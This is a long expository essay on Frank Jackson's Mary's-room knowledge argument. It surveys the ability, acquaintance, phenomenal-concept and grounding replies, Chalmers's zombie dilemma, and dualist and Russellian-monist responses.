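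Kind thinks that adding correctness does not solve the ability hypothesis's problem. One difficulty is that if "correctly" means "as red really looks", the hypothesis relies on what it was supposed to explain. A physicalist could instead say that someone imagines red correctly when their visual system enters a state sufficiently like the one it is in when they see red. Mary might do this once by luck without having the ability, just as a novice can hit one bullseye without being skilled. On this definition, she does gain an ability when she leaves the room. Lewis therefore needs to state his view more carefully, but Kind's argument does not seem to refute it.

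### Skills and truths

Brian Loar pointed out that Mary can put what she learns in an "if" clause, as in "If seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*". If somebody then tells her that seeing red is like this, she can conclude that it is not like that. The inference works because each step is true or false. The ability to ride a bicycle is neither, so nobody can use it as a premise.

Marianna raises a similar problem. After seeing the four slides, she can imagine, remember and recognise their colours, but she wrongly believes that the sky looks to other people the way the red slide looks to her. More practice at imagining would not correct this belief. Lewis can say that she lacks only ordinary information about which experience goes with which name. He said something similar about Vegemite, since a person who tastes it without being told what it is can name the taste later. But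 Loar's conditionals also contain a thought about what *this* is like, and Lewis has to explain what that thought adds to the information Mary already had.

A more general objection is that skills are knowledge of truths. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it. Mary's new skill would then be knowledge of a truth of the form "*w* is a way for me to imagine red".

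This definition is too broad. If Hannah has never tried to cycle and watches a cyclist go past, she can know that what the cyclist is doing is a way for her to ride a bicycle, but she does not know how to ride one. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that a person must know the truth under a "practical mode of presentation". They say little about what this is, except that having it involves complex dispositions to act, which Hannah lacks.

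Cath replied in 2009 that Lewis's followers can accept all this. In her room, Mary may already know that *w* is a way to imagine red, but only in a theoretical way. When she sees red, she comes to know the same truth in a practical way. She is then in a new state of knowledge but knows no new truth. This protects physicalism, though it makes the ability hypothesis hard to distinguish from the view that she learns an old fact in a new way. Alternatively, Lewis could stop calling the abilities "knowing how", and the argument about know-how would no longer apply to him. Daniel Stoljar also concludes, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, that Lewis can answer this objection.

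### Meeting a colour

Conee agreed with Lewis that Mary learns no new truth, but his examples led him to reject the claim that she gains abilities. He thought she gains acquaintance, which he treated as a third kind of knowledge alongside knowing truths and knowing how. Being acquainted with something means being aware of it as directly as a person can be, and for a quality such as the look of red, that means experiencing it.

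A physicalist can say that the look of red is a physical property of certain experiences. On this account, Mary knew every truth about this property while in her room, including who had experiences with it and when, but she had never been acquainted with it. Tye adopted a version of this view in 2009.

In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye defend the idea that people can know a thing as well as truths about it. Someone who spent a month sitting in Trafalgar Square would still not know London, because London has many other parts. A particular shade of red has no further parts, so a single look is enough to know it. Someone who then studies the physics of red will know more about it but won't know the colour itself any better.

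The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that "acquaintance" can mean either a kind of knowledge or just having an experience. If it means the experience, the hypothesis is trivial, because nobody denies that Mary has a new one. If it means knowledge, Conee has to show that this knowledge includes no new truth.

Alter argues that acquaintance with red does include knowledge of a fact, or at least makes such knowledge available. Once Mary has seen red, she can form the true belief that other people's experiences of tomatoes have *this* quality. Conee's 1994 account implies that she could already have known this truth in her room. She could have pointed to somebody who was looking at a tomato and thought "Tomatoes look *that* way", meaning whatever way they looked to that person.

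This seems too easy. Tye imagines Mary pointing at a scan of the brain state that, according to some physicalists, is the experience of red. She says "That is what it is like to see red", which is true, but she still does not know what it is like. When she says the same words about her own experience, she seems to know something different, even if she is referring to the same property both times.

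Conee could answer that "knows what it is like" has two meanings. Someone who hates what it is like to have a toothache hates a feeling, while someone who wonders what it is like wants the answer to a question. Mary might gain knowledge only in the first sense, by coming to know the look of red itself. But as Cath points out, Mary could also say "I always wondered what it is like to see red, and now I know". She had wondered about the answer to a question, so it is natural to think that she now has that answer.

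Grzankowski and Tye accept this and combine acquaintance with knowledge of truths. In their example, Mary sees red and thinks "Experiencing red is incredible". Someone then erases her memory of it and blocks her colour vision again. She watches a recording of the event without realising that she is the person in it, hears that the experience was incredible, and believes it. She has the same true belief, but she no longer knows what red is like. Grzankowski and Tye conclude that to know what red is like, Mary must both know a suitable answer to that question and hold it because of her own acquaintance with red.

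This explains how the physical description could contain every answer and still leave Mary not knowing what red is like. But an answer such as "Experiencing red is incredible" adds very little, because it would be just as true of many other colours and doesn't describe how red differs from them. If believing it is enough to know what red is like when the belief comes from seeing red, then the seeing must matter rather than the content of the belief.

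Gertler raises a different objection, that physicalists cannot explain why experience is the most direct way to know a colour quality. Having a physical property usually doesn't help much in knowing about it. A person who weighs 70 kilograms has to use a scale to find that out, just as anyone else would. If the look of red is also a physical property, physicalists need to explain why having an experience with that property is a better way to know it than measuring it. Gertler thinks dualists can explain this.

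A physicalist can use Lewis's machine to give part of an answer. The brain systems that recognise and remember experiences receive signals from the visual system and not from books, which would explain why Mary has to see red before these systems can respond to an experience of it. It doesn't yet explain why that response should count as more direct knowledge of the quality than a complete brain scan would provide. Robert Howell thinks every other physicalist reply to Mary relies on acquaintance. If he is right, this is a problem for Lewis as well as for Conee.

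### What the description would lack

On both views, Mary's description leaves out no information. Her reason to leave the room would be to see a sunset or become able to picture one, not to learn more about what the world contains.

The two views differ on how close a description could come to conveying what a colour is like. On the ability hypothesis, that depends on which colours the reader has already seen. "Midway between burgundy and fire red" would let Martha imagine cherry red as soon as she tried, because she has seen both neighbouring colours, but it would not help Mary, who has seen neither. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that such knowledge comes in degrees, from approximate to exact, so that even Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, had some knowledge of what it tastes like. By the same reasoning, a person who has seen only blues and yellows might get a rough idea of red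 from being told that it is as vivid as either and unlike both.

A person cannot become acquainted with a simple quality, such as a colour, bit by bit. They have either experienced it or not, and a longer description brings them no closer. Still, Grzankowski and Tye allow that people sometimes use "knows what it is like" more loosely. They imagine a nervous volunteer who has seen many colours but not red, and fears red will be like a terrifying hallucination. Mary, who has never seen a colour, tells him that it is a lot like orange. They think it is natural in that setting to say that Mary knows what red is like and that the volunteer now knows too.

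## Does she learn an old fact in a new way?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicalists most often reply to the knowledge argument that Mary gains a new true belief when she first sees red, but that a physical fact she already knew makes it true. This reply requires no non-physical facts, and it lets physicalists accept Loar's point that Mary can reason from what she has learned, which is awkward for Lewis.

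### One planet with two names

People once used "the morning star" for a bright object they saw before sunrise and "the evening star" for one they saw after sunset. Both are the planet Venus. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet and still reasonably believe that the evening star is not. If an astronomer corrects her, she learns something, but the fact that makes her new belief true is that Venus is a planet, which she already knew under the other name.

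The same fact can make more than one belief true. As Ball (2009) explains the idea in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, believing that Mark Twain is a writer is different from believing that Samuel Clemens is a writer, although there is only one fact about one man.

Suppose that seeing red is a certain pattern of brain activity, B. In her room, Mary believes that tomatoes cause B in people who look at them. After seeing a tomato, she also believes that tomatoes cause experiences like *this*. If being B and being like *this* are the same property, one fact makes both beliefs true. But Mary could not have inferred the second belief from the first, because neuroscience gave her the concept of B but not the phenomenal concept she now expresses with "*this*".

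This would also explain why the knowledge argument is so persuasive. Since the two concepts are independent, we seem able to imagine that everything Mary knew in her room is true and yet red looks different. On the old-fact view, this is no more possible than the morning star exploding while the evening star survives.

The comparison with Venus is imperfect, though. A book can teach a reader both names for the planet and explain that they name the same thing, but Mary has read every book about colour and still lacks one of the two concepts. Physicalists therefore need an account of phenomenal concepts that explains why she can't acquire the missing one by reading.

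### What Mary thinks when she sees red

John Perry compares Mary's new thought to "Today is Sunday". When she looks at a tomato and thinks "So seeing red is like *this*", the word "this" refers to a property of the experience she is having, just as "today" refers to the day it is said. A book can contain the word "this", but in her room she has no experience of red for it to refer to.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, objects that Mary's ignorance is not of this kind, because it does not depend on who or where she is. He could forget that he is David Chalmers, but nobody else who knew all the objective facts could be ignorant of that in the same way. By contrast, anyone who knew all the physical facts but had never seen red could be ignorant of what a tomato looks like to Mary in the same way she was.

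Perry's account also leaves unclear how "this" picks out the right experience. Someone who points and says "this table" can usually add a description, such as "the one to my left". If Mary picks out her experience by how it feels, the account relies on the felt quality it was supposed to explain. If she picks it out as "the kind of experience I am having now", she could have had the same thought while looking at a grey wall.

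Brian Loar thought that a phenomenal concept was an ability to recognise a kind of experience, used in thought. A hiker can learn to recognise a type of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist has a different concept, and the hiker may be surprised to learn that both refer to the same plant. After Mary has seen red, she can recognise a later experience as another one of those. Her concept refers to the property that triggers it, and nothing in her room triggered it. This is close to Lewis's machine, which needs to be shown a pattern before it can make a template. But Loar thought the concept could form part of a belief that is true or false.

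David Papineau and Katalin Balog think that Mary's thought contains a sample of what it is about. Similarly, a decorator might write "Paint the door this colour:" and add a dab of red paint. Anyone who copied only the words would leave out the colour. In Papineau's version, Mary's thought has the form "That state: ___", and an experience of red fills the blank, which words on a page can't do.

Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) contrasts this with the concept of water. A person can use any neurons to think about water, as long as they are connected to water in the right way. With a phenomenal concept, what the thought is made of helps determine what it is about. Mary can still think about red when she isn't seeing it, or about somebody else's experience of it, but Balog holds that these thoughts depend on earlier ones that did contain a sample. In 1996 Papineau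 suggested that a person could also use an imagined experience to refer to experiences of its kind, which Mary could do once she was familiar enough with red to picture it.

Papineau later gave up the comparison with quotation. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, he treats phenomenal concepts as a type of perceptual concept, which he compares to a stored template.

William Lycan proposed that people have an inner language in which the brain labels its own states. When Mary sees red, her brain produces a new word in this language for the state she is in. The word is simple, so nobody could build it from words she already had. No English expression, however long, has the same meaning, so a text cannot contain it. Other people who see red can't pass their inner words to each other either, but they don't need to, because each already has a word for the same type of state.

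The sample account gives the best explanation of why reading fails. On this account, Mary's thought needs an ingredient that books don't have, rather than a piece of information that hers left out. Joseph Levine doubts that this is enough, because something can be physically present in a thought without the thinker being aware of it. Every thought Mary has involves potassium ions in her nerve cells, for example, but this does not acquaint her with potassium. Balog would answer that having an experience feels like something, unlike containing potassium. Janet Levin argues in *What is a Phenomenal Concept?* that physicalists should stop trying to account for any special "presence" and keep a simple account like Perry's.

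### Does a second property come back in?

People could think of Venus in two ways because they identified it by two properties, being visible before sunrise and being visible after sunset. If Mary's case works the same way, she identified red experiences in her room by a physical property, such as which cells fire, and now identifies them by another property, such as how they feel. The physicalist has to say what this second property is. If it is non-physical, physicalism is false, and if it is physical, Mary already knew about it, so the physicalist still has to explain why it seems new to her.

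In *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, Ned Block traces this argument to an objection that J. J. C. Smart discussed in 1959 and attributed to Max Black. Stephen White has since done the most to refine it. Block wants to refute the argument but regards it as one of the major arguments for dualism.

Block answers by distinguishing two senses of "mode of presentation", the philosophers' term for a way of thinking of something. It can mean something in the thinker's mind, such as a word or an image, or it can mean the property by which the thought picks out its object. People had two ways of thinking of Venus and picked it out by two different properties. Block thinks that Mary also has two ways of thinking, but that a single property can be both what she thinks of and the means by which she picks it out in each case. Loar reached a similar result by holding that a phenomenal concept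 refers to its property directly, without relying on any other property.

This answer is consistent, but it makes Mary's case an exception. Even the hiker and the botanist use two properties, since the hiker recognises the cactus by how it looks to him. Chalmers points out that everyday examples of one thing under two concepts usually involve a second property, so they don't support the claim that phenomenal concepts can work without one.

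Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, adds that Loar never explains why two concepts that both refer directly should refer to the same thing. A physicalist can reply that an identity needs no explanation, because there is no reason why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. But a biographer can explain how one man came to have two names and how we know that he did. The physicalist has evidence that B and experiences of red always occur together, but a dualist who thinks that B causes those experiences would expect that too.

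### Chalmers's dilemma

On all these accounts, phenomenal concepts have some special feature, such as containing a sample of an experience. Physicalists hope that this feature will explain why Mary learns something she could not have worked out. They also hope that physical science can explain how people come to have concepts with this feature. If both explanations succeeded, physicalists could explain in physical terms why experience seems to resist physical explanation.

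Chalmers argues that no feature can do both. He asks us to imagine Zombie Mary, who is physically identical to Mary but has no experiences, which makes her what philosophers call a zombie. He assumes only that we can imagine a zombie without contradiction, not that one could exist, and most physicalists who hold the old-fact view agree that we can. He then asks whether Zombie Mary's concepts would have the special feature.

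Suppose first that we can coherently imagine zombie Mary without the feature. She has the same brain as Mary, so the physical facts about that brain do not explain why Mary's concepts have the feature. For example, direct acquaintance with the look of red would account very well for what Mary learns. But nobody could predict from a brain's wiring that its owner would be acquainted with anything, so the acquaintance is a second thing that physics can't explain.

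Now suppose that Zombie Mary must have the feature, because it follows from the physical facts. Then the feature does not explain what Mary learns, because Zombie Mary has it too and does not learn this. When Zombie Mary leaves the room, she gains the ability to sort red things together, and she can think "I am in this state now". But seeing red is not like anything for her, so she cannot discover what it is like. Perry's account is open to this objection, because a zombie could use the word "this" as competently as anyone else.

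The claim that Zombie Mary would not learn what Mary learns is the most disputed step. Chalmers supports it by imagining a debate between two zombies. One says they are conscious only in the sense that their brains perform certain functions, and the other insists they are conscious in a further sense. Dualists and the physicalists he is addressing agree that the second speaker would be right about us, but the first seems to be right about zombies. If so, zombies have false beliefs where we have true ones, and a feature they share with us can't be what makes our beliefs knowledge.

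In 1999 Balog suggested that the second zombie also speaks the truth, because its word "consciousness" refers to one of its brain states. Chalmers answers that we could perhaps imagine beings that have a substitute for consciousness, which he calls "schmonsciousness", and know about it just as well as we know about our experiences. But when people imagine zombies, they imagine beings with no such substitute.

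In 2012 Balog did not try to find a feature that escapes the dilemma. She pointed out that the same feature can have two descriptions:

| Description of the feature | Does physics explain why people have it? | Does it explain what Mary learns? |
|---|---|---|
| The thought contains an experience of red | No | Yes |
| The thought contains brain state B | Yes | No |

If physicalism is true, both rows describe one fact. We can't see this by reasoning, because only one of the descriptions uses a phenomenal concept. This is the same gap the physicalist started with, and Balog designed her account of phenomenal concepts to explain such gaps. She thinks Chalmers has found another instance of the same problem, and that her account explains it too.

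Chalmers had considered this type of reply and thought it circular. The account of phenomenal concepts was supposed to give us reason to believe that something physics can't explain might still be physical. If the account itself contains something physics can't explain, we already need that reason to accept the account. Balog replies that Chalmers's argument is circular too, because he assumes that a gap in physical explanation counts against physicalism, which is the point in dispute. She calls the result a stalemate and says that "a stalemate is enough to make physicalism a viable option".

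This is a good defence against the knowledge argument, which is supposed to refute physicalism and so fails if it leaves the question undecided. But the physicalist has conceded a lot. On Balog's view, physics can explain why a brain, including zombie Mary's, would form two sets of beliefs that it can't connect by reasoning. Physics does not explain in the same way why one of these sets amounts to knowing what red is like.

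### Does seeing red reveal what it is?

People who see Venus at dawn see a point of light, which tells them very little about what Venus is. This is partly why they can fail to recognise it in the evening. Philip Goff thinks that phenomenal concepts are different because they are "transparent", meaning that they reveal the nature of the experience they refer to. He accepts that the old-fact view defeats the knowledge argument as it stands, but thinks that transparency repairs it:

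1. When Mary sees red, she learns about the nature of red experiences.
2. If pure physicalism is true, her physical knowledge had already given her their complete nature.
3. She would then have had nothing left to learn about their nature, so pure physicalism is false.

Balog argues that experience reveals its nature in one sense but not in another. Seeing red shows Mary what the experience is like, because the experience itself is part of her thought, but it doesn't show her whether the experience is physical, because it doesn't break the experience down into neurons or functions. In 1995 Michael Tye held that the look of a colour has a physical nature, but that nobody can fully understand that nature without a phenomenal concept.

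Goff's argument works best if physical concepts and phenomenal concepts both reveal the nature of red experiences. Mary would then have grasped that nature clearly twice, and it would be strange if she did not recognise it the second time. A physicalist can resist the argument by denying that either kind of concept reveals so much.

A physicalist can fairly easily doubt that seeing red reveals the whole nature of the experience. When people look at a tomato, red does not seem to be a sign of something hidden, as the point of light at dawn is, but this is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden. The physicalist could instead say that Mary's neuroscience did not reveal the nature of the experience. That would answer Goff, but it would also mean that a complete physical description leaves out what red experiences really are, which few physicalists would want to say.

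### The bomb under the ground

Robert Stalnaker agrees with Perry that what Mary learns depends on her situation, but he thinks Perry was wrong to compare it to learning that today is Sunday. In Stalnaker's view, learning the day is like Marianna's discovery of which colour the sky is, but the puzzle arises when she first sees the colours.

Stalnaker's own example is a bomb disposal expert who points at the ground and says that there is a bomb *there*, and that it will explode within five minutes unless the team defuses it *now*. Someone in another city might know the bomb's coordinates and the exact time it is set to explode. Stalnaker thinks this person still lacks the information the expert gave the team, because nobody can separate it from the situation in which the expert gave it. If what Mary learns is similar, it belongs to the situation of someone who has seen red, and no lecture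 could teach it to her while she is still in her room.

Daniel Stoljar objects that the two cases differ. The person in the other city cannot have the thought that the expert expressed. But Mary can wonder in her room whether the fact she later learns is true, so her thought can't be tied to her later situation in the way the expert's is.

Stalnaker could reply that Mary wonders about it only in a general way. In her room she can ask "What is it like to see red?", just as the person in the other city can ask what the expert said, but she can't ask "Is it like *this*?" Anyone who thinks Mary lacks a phenomenal concept should find this reply attractive. But it would fail if Mary could already think everything that other people think about red experiences.

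### Borrowed concepts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, but he could still believe that beeches are trees. Tyler Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, the man accepts that he was wrong, rather than saying that he was using the word for a different disease. He seems to have had the same concept as his doctor all along, because he had borrowed it from other speakers.

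In 2009 Derek Ball and Michael Tye separately argued that Mary borrows the concept of a red experience in the same way. She hears lecturers talk about red experiences, and she can agree with them that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. If she and the lecturers share this belief, they share the concepts in it. So no concept of an experience is available only to people who have had that experience, which is what Ball means by saying that there are no phenomenal concepts.

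A defender of phenomenal concepts can answer that Mary has a substitute concept, which she happens to express with the same word. Ball gives three arguments against this:

- When Mary leaves the room, she can truly say that she used to wonder what it is like to see red and now knows. This suggests that she wondered about it using the concept she has now. Someone who had only ever thought of Venus as the morning star could not truly say that she used to wonder whether the evening star was bright.
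- People who see colour would need two concepts of red experience, one that they share with Mary and one that they don't. But they do not notice two sets of thoughts in themselves.
- Mary would learn a vast number of trivial things on her release, such as that what it is like to see red is not a number. She would not be surprised by any of this.

The last argument is weaker than the others. Someone who first hears of the evening star can also form a vast number of trivial beliefs, such as that the evening star is not a number, and nobody takes this to show that she already had the concept. The argument about wondering is better, because Mary would naturally say that she now knows what she used to wonder about.

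Defenders might also say that phenomenal concepts are too private for any public word to express, as Lycan's inner words are. Ball replies that anyone can make up a word, such as "red-p", for the quality they have in mind. Other people can then learn the word and use it with the same meaning, as the man in Burge's example did with "arthritis".

Ball thinks this result defeats the knowledge argument as well as the old-fact view. Marianna can ask which of the colours is the colour of the sky, and the only reason she cannot find out is that she lacks physical information about the slides. Ball infers that a person with all the physical facts could remain ignorant only if she could not think the thought in question. Mary can think that thought if she can borrow the concept.

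### Having a concept and mastering it

Torin Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, accepts for the sake of argument that Mary has borrowed the concept, but says that she has not *mastered* it. He gives the example of Joe, who has heard that water is H₂O but could not explain what a molecule is. Joe in a sense knows that water is H₂O, but a chemist understands this truth far better. Mary likewise knows truths about red experiences while still in her room, and comes to know them with mastery when she sees red.

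The difference matters because the knowledge argument is about what Mary could deduce. Someone who has only heard the phrase "prime number" can't prove that there are infinitely many primes, however well they reason, so their failure isn't evidence that a proof is impossible. But if someone who had mastered the concept and reasoned perfectly still couldn't find a proof, that would be strong evidence that there wasn't one. Alter concludes that both the knowledge argument and the old-fact view should be about mastery of concepts.

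Tye had already objected that mastery gives Mary no new knowledge. He imagines saying "That's an elm" to a friend who is the world's leading authority on elms. Unlike his friend, Tye relies on others for his grasp of the concept, but both of them know the same fact. If Tye later becomes an expert and says it again, he knows only what he knew before. Alter replies with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which somebody tells an early Greek philosopher that matter is energy. The philosopher might know this on trust. If he then learned enough physics to understand it, it would be natural to say he had discovered something.

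Ball objected in 2009 that the man with arthritis can learn the truth about his disease from his doctor, whereas Mary apparently can't learn what red is like from anyone. Alter answers that testimony can give Mary the kind of knowledge Joe has, but not mastery. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball replies that the appeal to mastery still fails, and that no such appeal is likely to succeed.

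Alter also considers a physicalist who uses the prime number example against him. On this view, the truth about how red looks may follow from the physical facts, and Mary may fail to deduce it only because she hasn't mastered the concept. Alter's reply draws on Chalmers. Suppose Mary has lived among colours for years, and so has mastered the concept, and then reads a complete physical description of a Martian. She still would not automatically know whether the Martian had experiences of red.

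Mastery is a useful idea, but it does not explain why Mary's reading failed. Joe could master the concept of H₂O by studying chemistry, and a beginner could master the concept of a prime number from a textbook. Mary has studied everything there is to read about red, so mastering the concept of a red experience must take something that no text provides. We need an account like Loar's or Balog's to say what that is. Yousofipour (2026), in *The Constitutive Nature of Phenomenal Concepts and the Limits of Externalism*, also finds the appeal to mastery inadequate, and replies to Ball and Tye that the experience is part of the concept. On this view, Mary can pick up the word for red from other speakers, but she needs the experience itself to complete the thought.

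## Would a gap in the description show that colour experience is not physical?

In 1927 Bertrand Russell wrote that a blind man could know the whole of physics, so whatever sighted people know that he does not is not part of physics. This could mean either that physics books do not state it or that it is about something non-physical. Russell drew no conclusion about physicalism. In *Grounding, Essence, and the Knowledge Argument*, Goff writes that few philosophers now dispute that Mary's story reveals a gap between knowing the physical facts and knowing the facts about experience. They disagree much more about whether the gap shows that something non-physical exists.

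### What physics can express and what exists

Owen Flanagan distinguished two kinds of physicalism in 1992. Metaphysical physicalism is the claim that everything that exists is physical. Linguistic physicalism is the stronger claim that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. If no physical description conveys how red looks, linguistic physicalism may be false, but the look of red could still be a physical property.

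Some philosophers held the linguistic view. According to Crane's *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, Rudolf Carnap defined physicalism in the early 1930s as the thesis that every sentence can be translated into physical language. Physicalists today usually make a claim about what exists, and a sentence that cannot be translated into physical language does not directly contradict that claim.

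Torin Alter pointed out in 1998 that the knowledge argument assumes people can learn every physical fact from lectures or books, which Jackson had not established. Jackson's only defence of this assumption in 1982 was a joke that if black-and-white television could not convey all the physical information, the Open University, which taught partly by television, would have to broadcast in colour. This shows at most that physics can be taught without colour, and leaves open whether lessons can cover every physical fact. Alter has since become a leading defender of the argument, and now holds that all physical facts are about structure. If so, lectures could plausibly convey them all.

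Jackson later offered a more serious reason to think that physicalism requires Mary to be able to work everything out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his 1995 example:

1. H₂O covers most of the planet.
2. H₂O fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little taste and is what people call "water".
3. Therefore, water covers most of the planet.

A gap in the description does not by itself show that colour experience is not physical. That conclusion follows if we add Jackson's premise that a deduction from physical facts fails only when the physical description is incomplete. Mary has the complete description, so if physicalism were true, she could deduce how red looks.

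The water example works because anyone who understands the word "water" knows roughly what water does. Physicalists who think that a phenomenal concept refers directly to its experience can reply that someone can understand "*this* look" without knowing what the experience does. If so, further facts about what red experiences do would never let someone deduce the look of red, even if that look were physical.

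### Facts that hold in virtue of physics

Most physicalists hold that Mary knows every physical fact and that she learns no new fact later. Moran rejects both claims in *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument*. He separates *narrowly* physical facts, which are those of fundamental physics, from *broadly* physical facts, which hold entirely in virtue of the narrow ones, a relation philosophers call grounding. For example, a radiator is hot in virtue of how its molecules move. Moran thinks that the fact of how red looks is broadly physical, and that Mary does not know it until she leaves the room.

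He gives three reasons for calling such a fact physical. It consists, in some sense, in the narrow facts that ground it, those facts explain it, and it has the same standing as the facts of chemistry and biology, which most people would call physical. He does not think a fact about how red looks is physical just because the physical facts fix it. G. E. Moore held that the natural facts about an action fix whether it is good, but that goodness is not a natural property. A dualist could similarly hold that brain states fix experiences, but that experiences are not physical.

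Moran then has to explain why Mary cannot deduce a fact from its own grounds. He borrows an example from Jonathan Schaffer, in which two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are bonded together. Some philosophers say that the three atoms exist but the molecule does not. Even if they are wrong, they do not contradict themselves, so a perfect reasoner could not refute them using only facts about the atoms. The reasoner would also need a law that atoms arranged like this make up a molecule. According to Moran, Mary lacks both the law that connects brain states with experiences and the phenomenal concept she would need to deduce how red looks.

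Mary seems to remain ignorant mainly because she lacks a concept. A lecturer could tell her the law about molecules, and she would understand it. But if the lecturer told her that a certain brain state grounds experiences of red, she still would not know what red looks like. Moran's reply therefore relies on phenomenal concepts about as much as the old-fact view does, although he thinks that what Mary learns is a new part of the world.

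Moran's laws are also hard to distinguish from a dualist's. The dualist David Chalmers thinks that laws connect brain states with non-physical experiences. Moran can say that his laws are about what experiences consist in, not what brains cause, but he doubts that anyone could define an experience in physical terms. Martine Nida-Rümelin and Donnchadh O'Conaill argue that a dualist can accept grounding too. Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute by using "physical" only in the narrow sense. The question is then whether the narrowly physical facts make it impossible for red to look any other way.

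### An argument against objectivity

Crane accepts that Mary learns a new fact and thinks the knowledge argument is sound, but denies that it refutes physicalism. A "fact" can be a truth that somebody knows or a piece of the world. The argument is about truths, and its "physical facts" are the truths a person can learn without having any special kind of experience. Crane thinks it shows that people can know some truths only if they have had certain experiences. Physicalists and dualists can both accept that.

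Inferring dualism from such a gap requires a further assumption. One candidate is that physical science can express the entire nature of anything physical. Another is that having an experience reveals its entire nature, which is the transparency thesis Goff defends. Crane, who is not a physicalist, considers both assumptions very strong and says that neither follows from Mary's story.

Crane does not think that Mary's discovery is trivial. He compares it with John Perry's example of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to warn the shopper who is making the mess, then realising that the sugar is coming from his own bag. A demon that knew every objective fact would be wrong to think "I am making a mess", but it would know exactly what Perry had discovered. But if the demon had never seen red, it could predict that Mary would say "This is what red looks like" without knowing what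 she had found out.

Objectivism is the view that an objective description of the world can be complete. In *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, Howell (2007) revises the knowledge argument to target this view. Mary has all the objective information about the world, but she understands the world better after leaving the room, so objective information is not enough for a complete understanding. This argument would refute objective versions of dualism as well as objective physicalism. In *Ontology Subjective Physicalism*, Howell adds that Thomas Nagel was right to target objectivism.

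Howell's view is subjective physicalism. In one version, a completed physics would refer to every property, including the look of red, but learning the physics would not give a person every way of understanding those properties. In a review of *Consciousness and the Limits of Objectivity*, Brown explains that, on this view, consciousness is wholly physical, but people can truly understand it only from the inside, by being acquainted with it.

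This reading of the Mary case explains why a dualist's lectures would also fail to teach her what seeing colour is like, but Jackson's original conclusion does not. The reading does not yet explain why a physical property should have an aspect that only people who have had that property can understand. Gertler raised the same objection to the acquaintance view.

Moran raises another difficulty. Suppose Mary hits her head and, by chance, her brain ends up in exactly the same state as the brain of someone who knows what red looks like but is not seeing it. If what people know depends only on their physical state, Mary now knows what red looks like even though she has never seen it. A physicalist should therefore probably say that the knowledge requires the right kind of brain state, which people normally reach by seeing red and cannot reach by reading.

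### Does "physical" still mean anything?

Nagel thought physical facts were objective because creatures with different senses could all understand them. For example, a deaf physicist and a blind one can learn the same facts about thunder. If only people who have seen red can understand a certain fact, it is unclear what would make that fact physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about Flanagan's reply. If physical facts do not have to be expressible in physical terms, it is hard to say what "physical" means.

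Coleman, in *Fred's red*, answers Nagel's version of this worry by distinguishing two senses of "objective". In the first sense, a property is objective if anyone with a suitable mind and senses could come to understand it. In the second, it is objective if people can understand it without having any special experience. Jackson's example of Fred shows that a property can be objective in the first sense but not the second. At first only Fred knows what red₁ looks like. Anyone who received his visual system in the transplant would know too, but only through experience.

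Coleman thinks physicalism needs physical properties to be objective only in the sense that anyone suitably equipped can access them. Nagel could then be right that everything physical is objective, and Mary's ignorance would still not be evidence against the look of red being physical.

This removes a reason to deny that the look of red is physical, but gives no reason to think that it is. If Fred's visual system produced a non-physical quale, the transplant recipient could experience it too. Adding that the physical facts fix the look of red doesn't show that the look is physical either, because an emergentist, who thinks that complex brains give rise to fundamentally new properties, can agree.

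Defining the physical too broadly causes the opposite problem. Montero points out that if "the complete physical truth" means the theory that accounts for everything, then Mary, who reasons perfectly, knows everything by definition. Alter, drawing on Howell's work, suggests defining physical properties as those that have implications for how things are distributed. Under that definition, whether the look of red is physical depends partly on whether it affects what happens.

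### Accepting that something is left over

Property dualists believe that experiences have non-physical properties, even if the brain has those experiences. On this view, Mary's lectures left out a property, which she discovers when she sees red. This is the simplest account of what she learns, but it is hard to say what the property does. When Mary says "So that is what red is like", her words come from movements of her vocal cords, which come from nerve signals that began when light reached her retina. Many philosophers think that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a principle they call causal closure. If they are right, the non-physical property is not needed to cause her words or any other physical event.

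The main ways to accept a remainder give different answers to this problem:

| View | What the look of red is | Does it affect what people do? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | A non-physical property that the brain produces | No | What people say about experiences is not caused by them |
| Interactionist dualism | A non-physical property that acts on the brain | Yes | Some physical events lack a sufficient physical cause |
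| Russellian monism | Part of the inner nature of matter, or something built from it | Yes | It is unclear how the natures of particles could add up to red |

Interactionism fits the ordinary belief that people stop at a red light partly because of how it looks. It is also testable. If the look of red affected the brain, a complete physiology would include nerve signals without a sufficient physical cause, and Mary would notice from her books that something was missing before she ever left her room. Neuroscience is too incomplete to rule this out, but interactionism requires such signals, and nobody has identified any.

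Russellian monists try to give experience a causal role while keeping causal closure. They start from the idea, which Goff defends in *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, that physics describes what matter does but not its inner nature. They think this inner nature either is experience or contains the ingredients of experience. The first view is a form of panpsychism.

In *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* (2019), Goff compares physics to an economist's equations. A symbol in the equations may stand for labour, such as digging a ditch, without describing what the digging is like. The digging is what the symbol stands for, not something extra that interferes with the economy. Similarly, "mass" may stand for something whose inner nature is a simple form of consciousness. Experience would then be the inner nature of the things that drive nerve signals, and would not have to act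 on those signals from outside.

In *An Argument Against Panpsychism*, McGinn objects that particles have very few properties, such as mass, charge and spin. If they have equally few mental properties, perhaps three or four, it is hard to see how these could produce the whole range of human experience. A small number may be enough, since a phone screen makes millions of colours from three lights. But those lights already look coloured, and no mixture of greys would produce red. So besides showing that there are enough simple qualities, a panpsychist needs to say what they are and how they combine into the look of red.

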